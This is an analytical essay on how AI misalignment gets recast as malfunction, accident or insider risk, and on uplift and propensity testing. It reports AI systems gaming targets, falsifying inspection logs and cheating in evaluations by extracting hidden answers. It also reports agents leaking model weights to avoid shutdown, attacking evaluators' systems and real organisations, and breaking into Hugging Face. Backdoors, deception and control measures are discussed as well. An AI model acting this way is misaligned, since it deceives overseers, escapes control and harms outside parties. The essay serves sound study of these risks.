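| It succeeds at an unintended objective | It holds back referrals until a slot is free, so that the 14 days start late | 97% |

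In everyday speech, only the agent that misreads dates has malfunctioned. Under the official definition, which covers any harmful departure from what the developer or user intended, all three agents have. Misalignment is therefore a kind of malfunction in the official sense. But the comforting conclusion that ordinary repair and quality control will take care of it depends on the everyday sense, so anyone who draws that conclusion from the official definition has changed the meaning of "malfunction" partway through the argument.

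Engineers could fairly answer that they have always checked more than the written specification. They distinguish verification, which checks a product against its specification, from validation, which checks whether the product serves its purpose. A doctor who reviewed a sample of bookings would soon notice urgent patients waiting behind routine ones, and the hospital could add urgency to the target. Many failures that people now call misalignment are probably of this sort, and a good validation process would find them.

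The agent that holds back referrals is harder to correct than a faulty brake, because it may find a way around each fix. If the hospital has clerks enter the referrals, the agent may start recording two-minute telephone calls as first appointments. If the hospital forbids that, a capable agent may find something else. Volkswagen's diesel cars also got around a check, by detecting emissions tests and running more cleanly during them, but people had written that software, and investigators could look for those people.

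This suggests that researchers could tell the cases apart by closing the route the agent used and seeing whether it finds another. They could also test the engineers' view by running PropensityBench on the models that Rabanser and colleagues scored for reliability. If the most reliable models almost never chose the harmful tool, classifying misalignment as unreliability would lose little. There is no strong reason to expect that result. Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy can improve a good deal while reliability hardly changes, and an agent's choice of goals could be just as independent of its reliability.

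### Dropping the line between misuse and misalignment

In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, which drew on research at OpenAI, Richard Ngo proposed that people stop dividing AI risks into misuse and misalignment. While AI systems are tools, a criminal uses one to do harm. Once they are agents, the criminal will tell one to do the harm by itself, and after that first step events will look much as they would if the agent had chosen to do it.

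Ngo thinks that the technical work overlaps as well. Monitoring AI systems for bad behaviour needs much the same tools as monitoring users. A model that behaves well until some condition makes it misbehave resembles a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that somebody planted during training. When AI systems pass each other secret messages, one system's output might make another misbehave, as a jailbreak can, though a human usually writes the jailbreak.

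Ngo argues that for governments, it matters more who is involved and how powerful they are. States have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, though people usually discuss these weapons as a danger from terrorists, who might exploit a freely available model. A state would have AI whether or not companies published their models, and publication might help everybody else defend themselves. A misaligned AI on a lone server in the Bahamas is also a very different problem from one that runs throughout a major army. Ngo would therefore sort threats by "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AI systems that try to grab power illegitimately, rather than by whether the humans or the machines are in charge.

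Katja Grace's *Misalignment and misuse* (2020) describes a case that seems to fit every category and none of them. Bob can buy an AI system that plans business strategy and will make his company thrive, but he suspects that if everyone buys such systems, the systems will control everything within a few hundred years. He buys it anyway, much as businesses run petrol vehicles despite climate change. Eventually the systems devote all the resources in the universe to keeping many twenty-first-century companies nominally successful.

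This sounds like misalignment because the machines' strange values win. But it also sounds like misuse, because Bob knew what might happen and preferred it to a future in which his business did worse. For the legislators who left the decision to Bob, it may have been an accident. Grace insists that an economy could naturally destroy the future this way, through trades that suit both the buyer and the machine at everyone else's expense.

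In the post against the words "accident" and "misuse", Krueger also makes the broader claim that most of the risk of an AI catastrophe is structural, as it is with climate change. Hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept a little more risk to it for a large personal benefit. Krueger expects competition to push developers to go ahead despite a danger they see or ought to see, whereas "misuse" suggests a supervillain and "accident" suggests something nobody could have foreseen. Newport's account of July lends this some support, since it cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI, racing to catch up with Anthropic, had received warnings of a breakaway hacking incident.

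The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, also thinks the debate dwells too much on rogue machines. Nielsen thinks the basic danger of a superintelligence is the power it would confer, whoever or whatever wielded it. Many people find a rogue AI implausible and so wrongly dismiss the whole danger.

Krueger also objects that the word "accident" absolves developers. Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's paper on the four risk areas, replied that the opposite might be true. He said that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or company did wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful.

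Three years later, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) made the same charge against "misaligned". Their paper, *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warns that investigators who concentrate on how OpenAI's models behaved, and neglect its managers' decisions, may end up making the company's defence for it. Critics have now said that "accident", "structural" and "misaligned" each excuse somebody, so concerns about blame are a poor guide to which category to use. A company can be negligent about a misaligned system, just as Newport's dog owner can be negligent about a dog.

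### Losing control when no AI gains it

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts from what people want to be able to do. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The definition excludes goals that would come about anyway, so humanity doesn't control the sunrise, however dependable it is. Power over other things isn't enough either, because a farmer who has a good harvest but cannot cook will still go hungry.

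On their account, control has four requirements. People must be able to set goals and change them. They need a working loop in which they sense what is happening, decide what to do and act. They need "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics for enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way. Finally, the goals of the different parts of an organisation or system must agree well enough. People can lose control if any of these requirements fails, and an AI system with the wrong goals is an example of only the last kind of failure.

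People can lose control without any AI gaining it. AI-generated fake evidence, for instance, could overwhelm the courts until judges could no longer sort true from false. Workers who rely on an AI assistant for years may lose the skill to make decisions without it.

The worker's assistant is a difficult case for the claim that loss of control requires a malfunction. It could give sound advice every day, exactly as its makers and users intended, and still leave people unable to manage alone. Stix and colleagues largely avoid this difficulty by leaving human disempowerment outside their scope, because they consider it too uncertain. Their claim may well hold for sudden losses of control over a particular system, but it does not extend to the slow losses that Chin and colleagues describe, in which everything works. The two arguments that misalignment needs no heading therefore conflict over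 whether control can be lost without a malfunction.

The drawback of this wider definition is how much it covers. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time. Their examples of misaligned goals include an Air Canada chatbot that offered discounts against company policy and an AI industry whose ecological impact conflicts with sustainability policies. They ask readers to specify who has lost control and at what level, which helps. But an official who used the definition to decide which incidents companies must report would still receive a very large number of reports.

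### Blurred cases and clear ones

Grace, Krueger, and Chin and colleagues argue convincingly that misuse and misalignment don't cover all the risks. That is a reason to add categories, such as the one Google DeepMind already has for structural risks, but it doesn't imply that misuse and misalignment are the same thing.

Ngo's argument works best for what happens after an agent has started to do harm. Defenders who find an intruder in their network need to shut it out, whoever sent it. But Ngo sets aside the first step toward harm, which is what separates a test of capability from a test of propensity. Planted backdoors and deceptive models, one of Ngo's technical pairs, also differ at that step. Somebody chose the backdoor's trigger and may have left traces in the training data, whereas nobody chose the condition under which a deceptive model changes course.

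The proposed replacement category, the misaligned coalition, also has gaps. It doesn't obviously cover Bob and his business software, because they break no law and seize nothing. It also doesn't obviously cover a lone agent that cheats on a test but doesn't seek power.

In Grace's story, the outcome depended on both Bob's choice and the machines' values, so changing either would have prevented it. A test that revealed those values would be useful, though not to Bob, who already suspects the truth and buys the system anyway. Someone else, perhaps a regulator, would have to act on the result, and this is where Krueger's point about incentives is most persuasive.

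In a comment on Krueger's post, Rob Bensinger imagined a would-be dictator whose AI doesn't obey. He classified this as an accident, because the dictator's intentions don't matter if the AI won't carry them out. In another comment, Steven Byrnes imagined two countries whose AI systems fight a war as instructed and wipe out humanity in the crossfire, which Byrnes would call neither misuse nor an accident. The table compares these cases with the others and shows what each kind of test could contribute.

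| Case | Test that orders the model to do harm | Test that watches what it does unasked | What both tests miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal orders an attack from an obedient model | Useful | Little use | How many criminals have access |
| An agent on honest work cheats to reach its target | Little use | Useful | Whether anyone checks the results |
| A would-be dictator's AI pursues its own aims | Useful | Useful | How the dictator obtained it |
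| Bob's business software slowly takes over | Little use, since Bob orders nothing forbidden | Useful, if somebody other than Bob acts on it | Bob's reasons for buying |
| Two obedient military systems destroy bystanders | Some use | Little use | The war |
| Workers forget how to decide without a sound assistant | Little use | Little use | Nearly everything |

The last two rows support those who want to look beyond the model. The first two are the clear cases. They need opposite tests, and an official who put them under one heading could easily miss that.

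## The view that recast categories win entry and widen later

Some people would recast misalignment on purpose. An official who already oversees industrial accidents or security leaks has a budget, legal powers and staff, and could apply them to AI at once. A new category for misalignment would first need a definition, and people would disagree about whether machines have goals at all. It may be better to list the risk under a category that officials accept, then widen that category later to cover what it leaves out.

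Similarly, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini recommends in *Machines of ruthless efficiency* that the various groups worried about AI first persuade everyone else that things might go wrong, and only then debate how frightened to be and what to do.

The plan depends on that later debate still being able to change the law. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *On the long term importance of current AI policy*, AI policy researcher Nicolas Moës doubted that this would be easy. He said that laws are "quite sticky" and that the first one to pass will probably shape the limits within which later ones evolve. This is a reason to get a category into the first law, but also to worry about what that category leaves out.

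### Calling misalignment an accident

In the Effective Altruism Forum post *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms*, Lee Sharkey (2017) asked people working on AI safety to talk more about "AI accidents" and less about "AI risk". Sharkey borrowed Dario Amodei and colleagues' definition of an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from a poorly designed AI system.

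This definition sets no upper limit on the size of an accident, so the largest ones are up for discussion unless someone excludes them. Sharkey's examples include racist software in the courts, a household robot that cooks the cat when told to cook something for dinner, and a "paperclip maximiser", an imagined superintelligence that sacrifices everything to make paperclips. An official who accepts the small cases has accepted the category, and can then disagree only about how large an accident to consider. Sharkey thought this would help most in hierarchical organisations such as governments, where raising extinction can be embarrassing.

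A later LessWrong post, *Proposal*, online by mid-May 2023, recommends calling the risk from unaligned AI a type of accident risk, in the sense of an industrial accident. The term would supplement "existential risk" and distinguish the risk from misuse. Part of the term's appeal is that heavy machinery comes with rules. A factory owner can't satisfy a safety inspector with good intentions or one expert's brilliant plan, and has to use established methods of risk management. The post also recommends starting from the idea of AI as a machine and treating comparisons with human psychology as models, so that people don't project human desires onto AI.

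Commenters on both posts objected. One of Sharkey's readers warned that choosing appealing language over precise language would lead to a "motte and bailey", an argument in which people advance a controversial claim and retreat to a safer one when challenged. Here the safe claim would be that everyone should prevent accidents, and the controversial one would support a specific long-term programme for superintelligence, associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

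The opposite outcome, in which everyone accepts the safe claim and then works on nothing else, might be at least as worrying for the content of a category. Another reader said most of robotics could count as accident prevention, because robots are always crashing into things, and asked whether a student on an AI safety course should expect "Robot mishaps or the alignment problem?" The same reader recalled chemists relabelling their work as nanotechnology when that was where the money was. Sharkey thought such confusion unlikely. He expected that if funders treated the two fields as one, money would be more likely to spill over from everyday AI safety into work on much more advanced systems. Neither offered figures. Comparing a funder's grants before and after such a renaming would show which way the money went.

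Another objection was that "accident" would take on the negative associations of "AI risk", as polite words often take on those of the words they replace. Sharkey accepted that this could happen but didn't think it was a reason to give up on better language. It might even be a sign of success, since "accident" would take on those associations only if people had begun to connect it with the larger concern. But officials who had accepted the word because it sounded harmless might then want to drop it. Familiar terms can also go out of favour for unrelated reasons. In a comment on Krueger's post against the accident and misuse labels, Olivier Coutu noted that road-safety specialists are abandoning "accident".

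The most serious objection is that "accident" means a departure from normal working. One of Sharkey's critics argued that the central worry about advanced AI is that its normal working will be destructive, because nobody knows how to write a specification that it could safely follow to the letter. A supporter of the LessWrong proposal conceded that some people working on AI safety might dislike "accident" because it implies a safe default path, but still recommended the word for the general public. Another commenter there thought the word might describe how a dangerous AI came to exist, but that what followed would be more like a war, because the AI would be choosing to act against people.

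Grace distinguishes these cases by who wanted the bad outcome. In misalignment the AI wanted it, while in an accident nobody in power did, but it happened through error. Calling misalignment an accident removes this distinction. An inspector looking for departures from normal operation might pass the hospital agent that met its 14-day target by holding back referrals, because it was running smoothly.

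### Treating the model as an insider

Comparing AI models to untrustworthy employees keeps the idea of an agent that may act against the organisation. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), asked companies to treat AI models as "insider risks". Companies have spent decades learning to manage powerful people who already have access to their systems, by giving each person an identity, limiting what they can reach and logging what they do.

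Nadella would apply the same discipline to models, and in some ways go further. Software outside the model should enforce the model's permissions. Every meaningful action should leave a tamper-proof record that people can read, and no model should be responsible for checking its own work. An authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. Companies should also assume from the start that the model is compromised, so they can contain it without waiting for evidence of bad intent.

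These rules would probably have caught the lift inspection agent from earlier. It could not have both edited the log and certified the result, and a separate record of visits would have exposed the two false entries.

The comparison leaves out how the agent came to prefer a good figure to a true one. Nadella proposes containment while "setting aside the hard problem of alignment", and urges caution because a capable actor can make mistakes or be compromised. Neither reason quite describes a model that has learned the wrong objective in training. Nadella does begin the essay, though, by noting that nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights, and gives this as the reason for building controls outside the model.

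For a bank that rents a model, that is a sensible place to start, because the bank can't retrain it. The developer differs from an employer, who doesn't form an employee's character and can dismiss someone who turns out to be dishonest. The developer shapes the model's tendencies, runs many copies of it for other customers, and may train its successor in much the same way. If the property company replaced the lift agent, the same model could still be falsifying fire-door inspections somewhere else.

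Nadella's rule on disclosing incidents has the same gap, since it doesn't mention training. Companies would report what went wrong, which controls failed and how to prevent a repetition, including details that change an agent's behaviour while it is running. But Nadella also wants independent auditors to be able to judge whether a system's behaviour is "aligned with the original intent", and an auditor who took that seriously might well ask where a different intent had come from.

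There is a little evidence so far that the comparison is becoming narrower. Nadella repeated it at a Commonwealth Bank event in Sydney in November. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, reported the advice as giving every agent an identity, permissions and an audit trail, and recommended that companies adopt AI the way a bank hires. The post dropped the emergency brake and the assumption that the model is already compromised. This is only one commentator's short post, but it is the opposite of what someone expecting the category to widen would hope to see.

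Insider risk can cover more than this. Delaney and colleagues, for instance, wanted evidence of the model's motive as well as the employee's. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI. It included hostile operations by AI models in its definition of "insider threats" more than a year before Nadella's essay. One of its examples is a model that copies its own weights out of the company.

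### How the missing content could return

The EU code and the law behind it, the AI Act, illustrate most of the ways a document can leave room for later content. The code is not an example of misalignment returning after being left out, because its drafters named misalignment from the start as a possible source of loss of control.

One route to widening is an open-ended clause. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must assess four specified risks and then look for others. The code describes its list of risk sources as non-exhaustive, and one of its recitals calls for interpreting it according to its purpose because AI changes so quickly. Officials can therefore add a new concern without amending the code. The European Commission has begun to do this for AI agents, in a reading it calls preliminary. It cites risk sources that concern what an agent can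 do and the setting it works in, namely autonomy, long-range planning, access to tools, human oversight and interaction with other AI systems. It could also have cited the code's list of propensities but did not, so even a clause that works as intended may bring agents under the code without covering their objectives.

Disputed ideas can also enter the code through that list. It is in an appendix and names ten propensities, starting with misalignment with human intent and including power-seeking, collusion with other AI systems, bias, hallucination and unreliable performance. Drafters who can't agree to make an idea a main heading can put it in an appendix, and their successors can make it a required test. However, a company can concentrate on the easiest item in a long list. CSET chose hallucination as its example of a propensity. That is reasonable in a short explainer, but a company deciding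 what to measure may be tempted to make the same choice.

An incident could also force a change if it doesn't fit the heading. Investigators of misuse look for a user who wanted the harm, and if there isn't one, the misuse heading is clearly wrong. Malfunction and insider risk are harder to rule out, because after almost any incident somebody can say that a component or a control failed. Incidents should therefore widen misuse headings more readily than the other two, even though those look closer to misalignment. Good reporting rules could reduce the difference. The EU code calls for an analysis of the factors that contributed to a model's harmful outputs, which is broad enough to include how the model was trained.

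Finally, content could return at a scheduled review. *Article 112* of the AI Act requires the Commission to report by 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, on matters including whether to extend existing area headings. The Commission must also check the Act's lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices once a year. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter suggested a faster timetable for it, with reviews about every two years and emergency updates only in very rare cases.

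Legislators amended the AI Act in 2026, two years before the first of the four-yearly reports was due. Reopening a law gives people a chance to weaken it as well as to add what was missing. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the changes included two new prohibitions and more enforcement powers for the EU's AI Office, but also later dates for the rules on high-risk systems.

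Each route implies something that the revision histories of the main documents could confirm or refute:

| Route | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended clause | Guidance or company reports place a model's own objectives under the old heading before anyone amends the text | Successive guidance adds new abilities and uses, but no objectives or propensities |
| List of propensities | A listed propensity later gets its own threshold or required test | The list stays in the appendix while release decisions depend on capability alone |
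| Unexplained incident | The next version cites the incident and adds the model's objectives, with misuse headings changing most readily | The next version only tightens permissions and security |
| Scheduled review | The content arrives at a planned revision, even without a recent incident | Planned revisions pass without it, or remove the heading |

A document may begin with a recast heading and add misalignment later without the heading having helped. A burst of public concern could push misalignment into every document at once, including those that had never mentioned it under any name. A fairer test would compare documents that began with a recast heading with similar ones that had none. If the heading makes misalignment easier to add, the documents that had it should add misalignment sooner.

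A recast category has not widened if drafters address misalignment by creating a separate category. The recast category might still have helped by getting officials used to the subject, but the drafters would have ended up writing the separate category that recasting was supposed to make unnecessary.

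## Whether the tests that follow measure what models tend to do

If the heading a risk is placed under influences how it is tested, developers who treat AI risk as misuse would mostly test what people can do with a model, and those who treat it as unreliability would mostly count wrong answers. Few of either group's tests would record what a model does when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. Studies from 2025 and 2026 partly fit this prediction, but the heading is often not the best explanation for the choice of test.

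### An uplift trial in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be dangerous if misused. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet.

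The participants then worked unaided in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. A virus of the kind used in gene therapy stood in for a dangerous one. The organisers told them what to achieve but gave them no instructions, and the list of available materials included some useless ones. Assessors judged the results without knowing who had used a model.

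The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

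Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, though the margin of error included no effect. The models were from mid-2025, and newer ones may well help more.

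Like any uplift trial, this one could not show what a model would attempt on its own. A tendency to deliberately give poor advice could have made a model look safer, because fewer people would have succeeded with its help and the measured uplift would have fallen. The models did often suggest wrong DNA sequences and materials. Lack of skill is a much more likely reason than intent, but the success rates would look the same either way.

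### A test of what a model does unasked

In a propensity test, researchers give a model ordinary work and an opportunity to do harm, and count how often it takes the opportunity. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) includes a simple example, in which the model's goal is to avoid ten minutes offline. It can either take a harmless option or send its company's secret model weights to an unauthorised outsider, and the researchers randomise the order of the two options.

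A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so researchers can see how likely it is to pick an option without running the test thousands of times. The probability of the harmful choice averaged 0.84 across ten wordings of the question. The researchers also ran the test 30 times, letting the model choose an option and then write out its action. It chose the harmful option 24 times, and its action matched its choice in every run.

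This may be less alarming than it looks, because the prompt describes the setting as a fictional, disconnected sandbox and permits both actions. A model could reasonably treat that as a game. The figures also come from a single example, so they are weak evidence of how the model behaves in general.

PropensityBench is more convincing on this point because it includes explicit warnings against the harmful tools. But the rate at which models used those tools also depended heavily on the tools' names. Sehwag and colleagues call the models' alignment shallow because the models often avoided harm only when the wording made it obvious.

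A single rate therefore needs a description of the circumstances that produced it. *Propensity Inference* (2026) studies those circumstances directly. Its researchers registered their plan in advance, built 11 test environments and chose 12 features of a situation that might affect how often models do things nobody has sanctioned. They collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models and fitted logistic regressions to them. In simplified form, the calculation is:

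log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₁₂*x*₁₂

Here *p* is the chance that the model does something unsanctioned. Each *x* is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and the matching *b* gives the size of its effect. A *b* of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds, so a model that misbehaved in 1 per cent of runs would misbehave in about 2 per cent with the feature present. The equation lets the researchers estimate the effect of one feature while holding the other 11 constant.

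The two designs differ at almost every step:

| | Uplift trial | Propensity test |
|---|---|---|
| Who wants the harmful result | The volunteers aim for a harmless stand-in, on instructions | Nobody asks for it |
| What the researchers vary | Whether a person has the model | The situation the model is in |
| What they count | People who complete the task | Runs in which the model takes the harmful option |
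| What could make the result too low | People use the model badly, or it withholds its best work | The model recognises the test and behaves better |
| What could make the result too high | Volunteers have better equipment than most criminals | The model plays along with an obvious fiction |

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took their main case studies from runs in which the model never mentioned being in an evaluation, but still thought this "far from enough" to rule out subtler awareness of being tested. They also want to know why a model acted as it did, since it may have failed to recognise a harm or may have recognised it and gone ahead.

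These difficulties support the idea that some companies leave misalignment off their lists because they lack a good test for it. Capability is easier to judge. For instance, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* compares models with human experts, who scored 22 per cent on a test of practical virology. There is no such obvious standard for how often a model may leak secrets.

### What public benchmarks ask

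Benchmarks are standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models. In August 2025, researchers compared six public benchmarks with the capabilities and propensities listed in the EU's code of practice. They used a language model to label each of 194,955 questions with the listed items it tested, if any.

The second version of the paper reports that, on average, 61.6 per cent of a benchmark's relevant questions tested for a tendency to hallucinate and 31.2 per cent tested for unreliable performance. No questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or carry out AI research autonomously.

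The first version gave different figures, with hallucination at 53.7 per cent and discriminatory bias second at 28.9 per cent, because it pooled all the questions. MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions, made up 59 per cent of the pool, and BBQ, a test for social stereotypes, made up another 30 per cent. BBQ supplied nearly all the bias questions, so its size inflated that category. The later version calculates each category's share within each benchmark and then averages the six shares, so TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods with 790 questions, counts as much as MMLU, which has 115,700.

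| What the questions test | Number of questions | Share of the whole pool | Average share per benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 104,640 | 53.7% | 61.6% |
| Lack of reliable performance | 36,258 | 18.6% | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 28.9% | 17.2% |
| Misalignment with human intent | 813 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Offensive cyber capability | 31 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capability | 17 | 0.01% | 0.004% |
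| Pursuit of goals or power | 15 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Evading oversight, self-replication, autonomous AI research | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one question can test several things.

To check the labels, specialists in AI safety, ethics and regulation labelled 597 questions by hand. They measured their agreement on a fifth of the sample and settled disagreements by discussion. The researchers tried three language models on the same questions and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which matched the specialists best. They measured the match with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two people would agree on 50 per cent of questions by chance but agree on 90 per cent, they have gained 40 of the 50 percentage points possible above chance, so kappa is 0.8. Gemini scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, both good results.

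That check is much stronger for common categories than for rare ones. A category with 15 questions in the whole pool would probably not appear among 597, so the specialists could hardly test whether Gemini detected it. The zeros are still believable, because a written question involves no overseer for a model to evade and no computer for it to copy itself to.

The labels also make interest in hallucination look greater than it is. More than 80 per cent of the hallucination questions came from MMLU, mostly because the labelling treated a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. Most of the 813 misalignment questions also came from MMLU and tested knowledge of ethical theories. They don't measure how a model tends to behave, since a model could answer them all correctly and still falsify an inspection log.

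Public benchmarks are therefore skewed towards reliability and have very little on weapons. This counts against the idea that misuse has displaced everything else, and fits better with the idea that misalignment is absorbed into reliability. But official headings probably didn't cause the skew, because five of the six benchmarks date from 2022 or earlier and the EU published its code in 2025. The benchmarks' designers mostly wanted to compare what models knew and how well they reasoned.

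These counts also don't show what AI companies test privately. The researchers chose the six benchmarks because companies often publish results on them, and they acknowledge that companies also commission confidential evaluations from groups such as METR and Apollo Research. Companies have good reason to keep detailed questions about weapons secret, so the 17 public ones probably understate companies' testing on weapons in particular. To find out whether headings influence what a company tests, one would need the company's internal list of tests.

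### Cheating in capability tests

Some of the best data on what models tend to do come from tests designed to measure something else. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability by hiding a string of characters, called a flag, in a simulated computer system and asking a model to find it. Each task has rules about what the model may attack, and AISI counts it as cheating if the model breaks a rule or takes a shortcut outside the task's scope to reach the goal. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI had a language model review the reasoning and actions in each run and mark attempts to cheat.

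Every model that AISI examined sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted to. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, with 475 runs per model. If the runs were roughly independent, chance could explain the differences among the three OpenAI models, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos Preview. AISI regards all its rates as lower bounds because the model reviewing the runs may have missed some attempts.

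AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often, and it attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models. This weighs against early evidence, cited in the International AI Safety Report, that more capable models are more likely to find behaviours that training accidentally rewards. But AISI's result covers only a handful of models on one kind of task, which is too little to settle whether capability affects cheating.

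The cheating rate also mixes different kinds of failure. When AISI asked the models about their conduct afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some called it allowed, which AISI thinks may have been a genuine misunderstanding. In other runs, the model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway. Google DeepMind's scheme would probably class those runs as misalignment and a genuine misunderstanding as a mistake.

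One model cheated with unusual persistence on a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible. It ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems, which set off a security alert. In another hacking evaluation, AISI ran one challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual cyber filters, took the other two. That is about 8 per cent of runs, but the figure combines several models, so it doesn't measure the propensity of either Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

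METR (2026), an independent evaluator, had already detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR was measuring the model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs:

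| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

The estimate that leaves out cheating is so uncertain because it has no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting every success is also a problem, even if the concern is criminals, who don't care about the rules, because some of the model's routes to success exploited flaws in METR's tests that a real target wouldn't have. METR concluded that none of the three estimates was a robust measure of capability, and relied partly on other benchmark results from OpenAI when it judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

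METR says it focused on capability rather than alignment because it considers capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. That is a reasoned choice about risk, and it would make sense whatever the problem was called. METR also found the cheating somewhat reassuring because it was overt and OpenAI had reported related incidents, which suggested that more dangerous tendencies would probably come to light too. But METR might become more worried if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. A falling rate of misbehaviour is therefore hard to interpret without access to a company's internal systems.

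METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

Capability headings didn't prevent AISI or METR from noticing bad propensities, but they may have affected what the testers did with those findings. Both groups had to look for cheating partly because it could spoil a capability score, and AISI checks its published results by hand to make sure successful cheating hasn't inflated them. A tester who only wanted a clean score could remove the suspicious runs and never publish how many there were.

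The clearest example of a heading shaping how researchers read a result is *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a risk report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The researchers measure "uplift" in hacking with flag-finding tasks much like AISI's, but AI agents attempt the tasks alone, and their success is treated as a proxy for the help a human attacker would get. Hong and colleagues' trial gives reason to doubt that proxy, at least in biology, where models that outperform experts on written tests gave novices only modest help in the laboratory. Liu and colleagues test for dishonesty and deliberate underperformance under a separate heading for deception and scheming, but their hacking runs could also have shown how often agents break the rules of a task.

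### OpenAI's test after the July incident

After its agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises computer systems outside the scope of its task. The company could reuse ExploitGym, the set of hacking tasks the agents had been working on during the incident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this propensity "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with the harness and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any request) used in ChatGPT.

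OpenAI adds in its technical report on the incident that these experiments were preliminary. It reports a fall to less than 1 per cent of the baseline when the model was given the harness and system prompt of Codex, its coding agent. The baseline was the model's behaviour under the shorter, more general instructions that OpenAI gives research models.

OpenAI published the ratio without the underlying rates, and its meaning depends heavily on them. Suppose people run a model a million times a year on tasks like these. After a 100-fold fall, the model would still attack something it shouldn't in 2,000 runs if the baseline was 20 per cent, but in only one run if the baseline was one in 10,000.

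The precision of the estimate also depends on the number of test runs. With 1,000 runs in each setting, a fall from 20 to 0.2 per cent would mean 200 events in one and two in the other. With so few events in the second setting, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 30-fold to 800-fold. The reduction would probably still be large, but the data would not support a claim as precise as "over 100x".

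The ratio also doesn't show what caused the change, because the harness and the instructions both differed, and the Codex instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds. Varying them separately, as *Propensity Inference* did with its 12 features, would show how much of the effect came from the instructions alone. It would also help to know whether the model behaved as well after many hours of failure as it did at the start.

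Even with these gaps, the result shows that a tester can't assume a propensity measured in one setting applies in another. OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for the hacking evaluation to find out the most its models could do. The production setting is the relevant one for customers, but people whose systems an agent can reach from inside the company are exposed to the research setting, which has fewer instructions and weaker safeguards.

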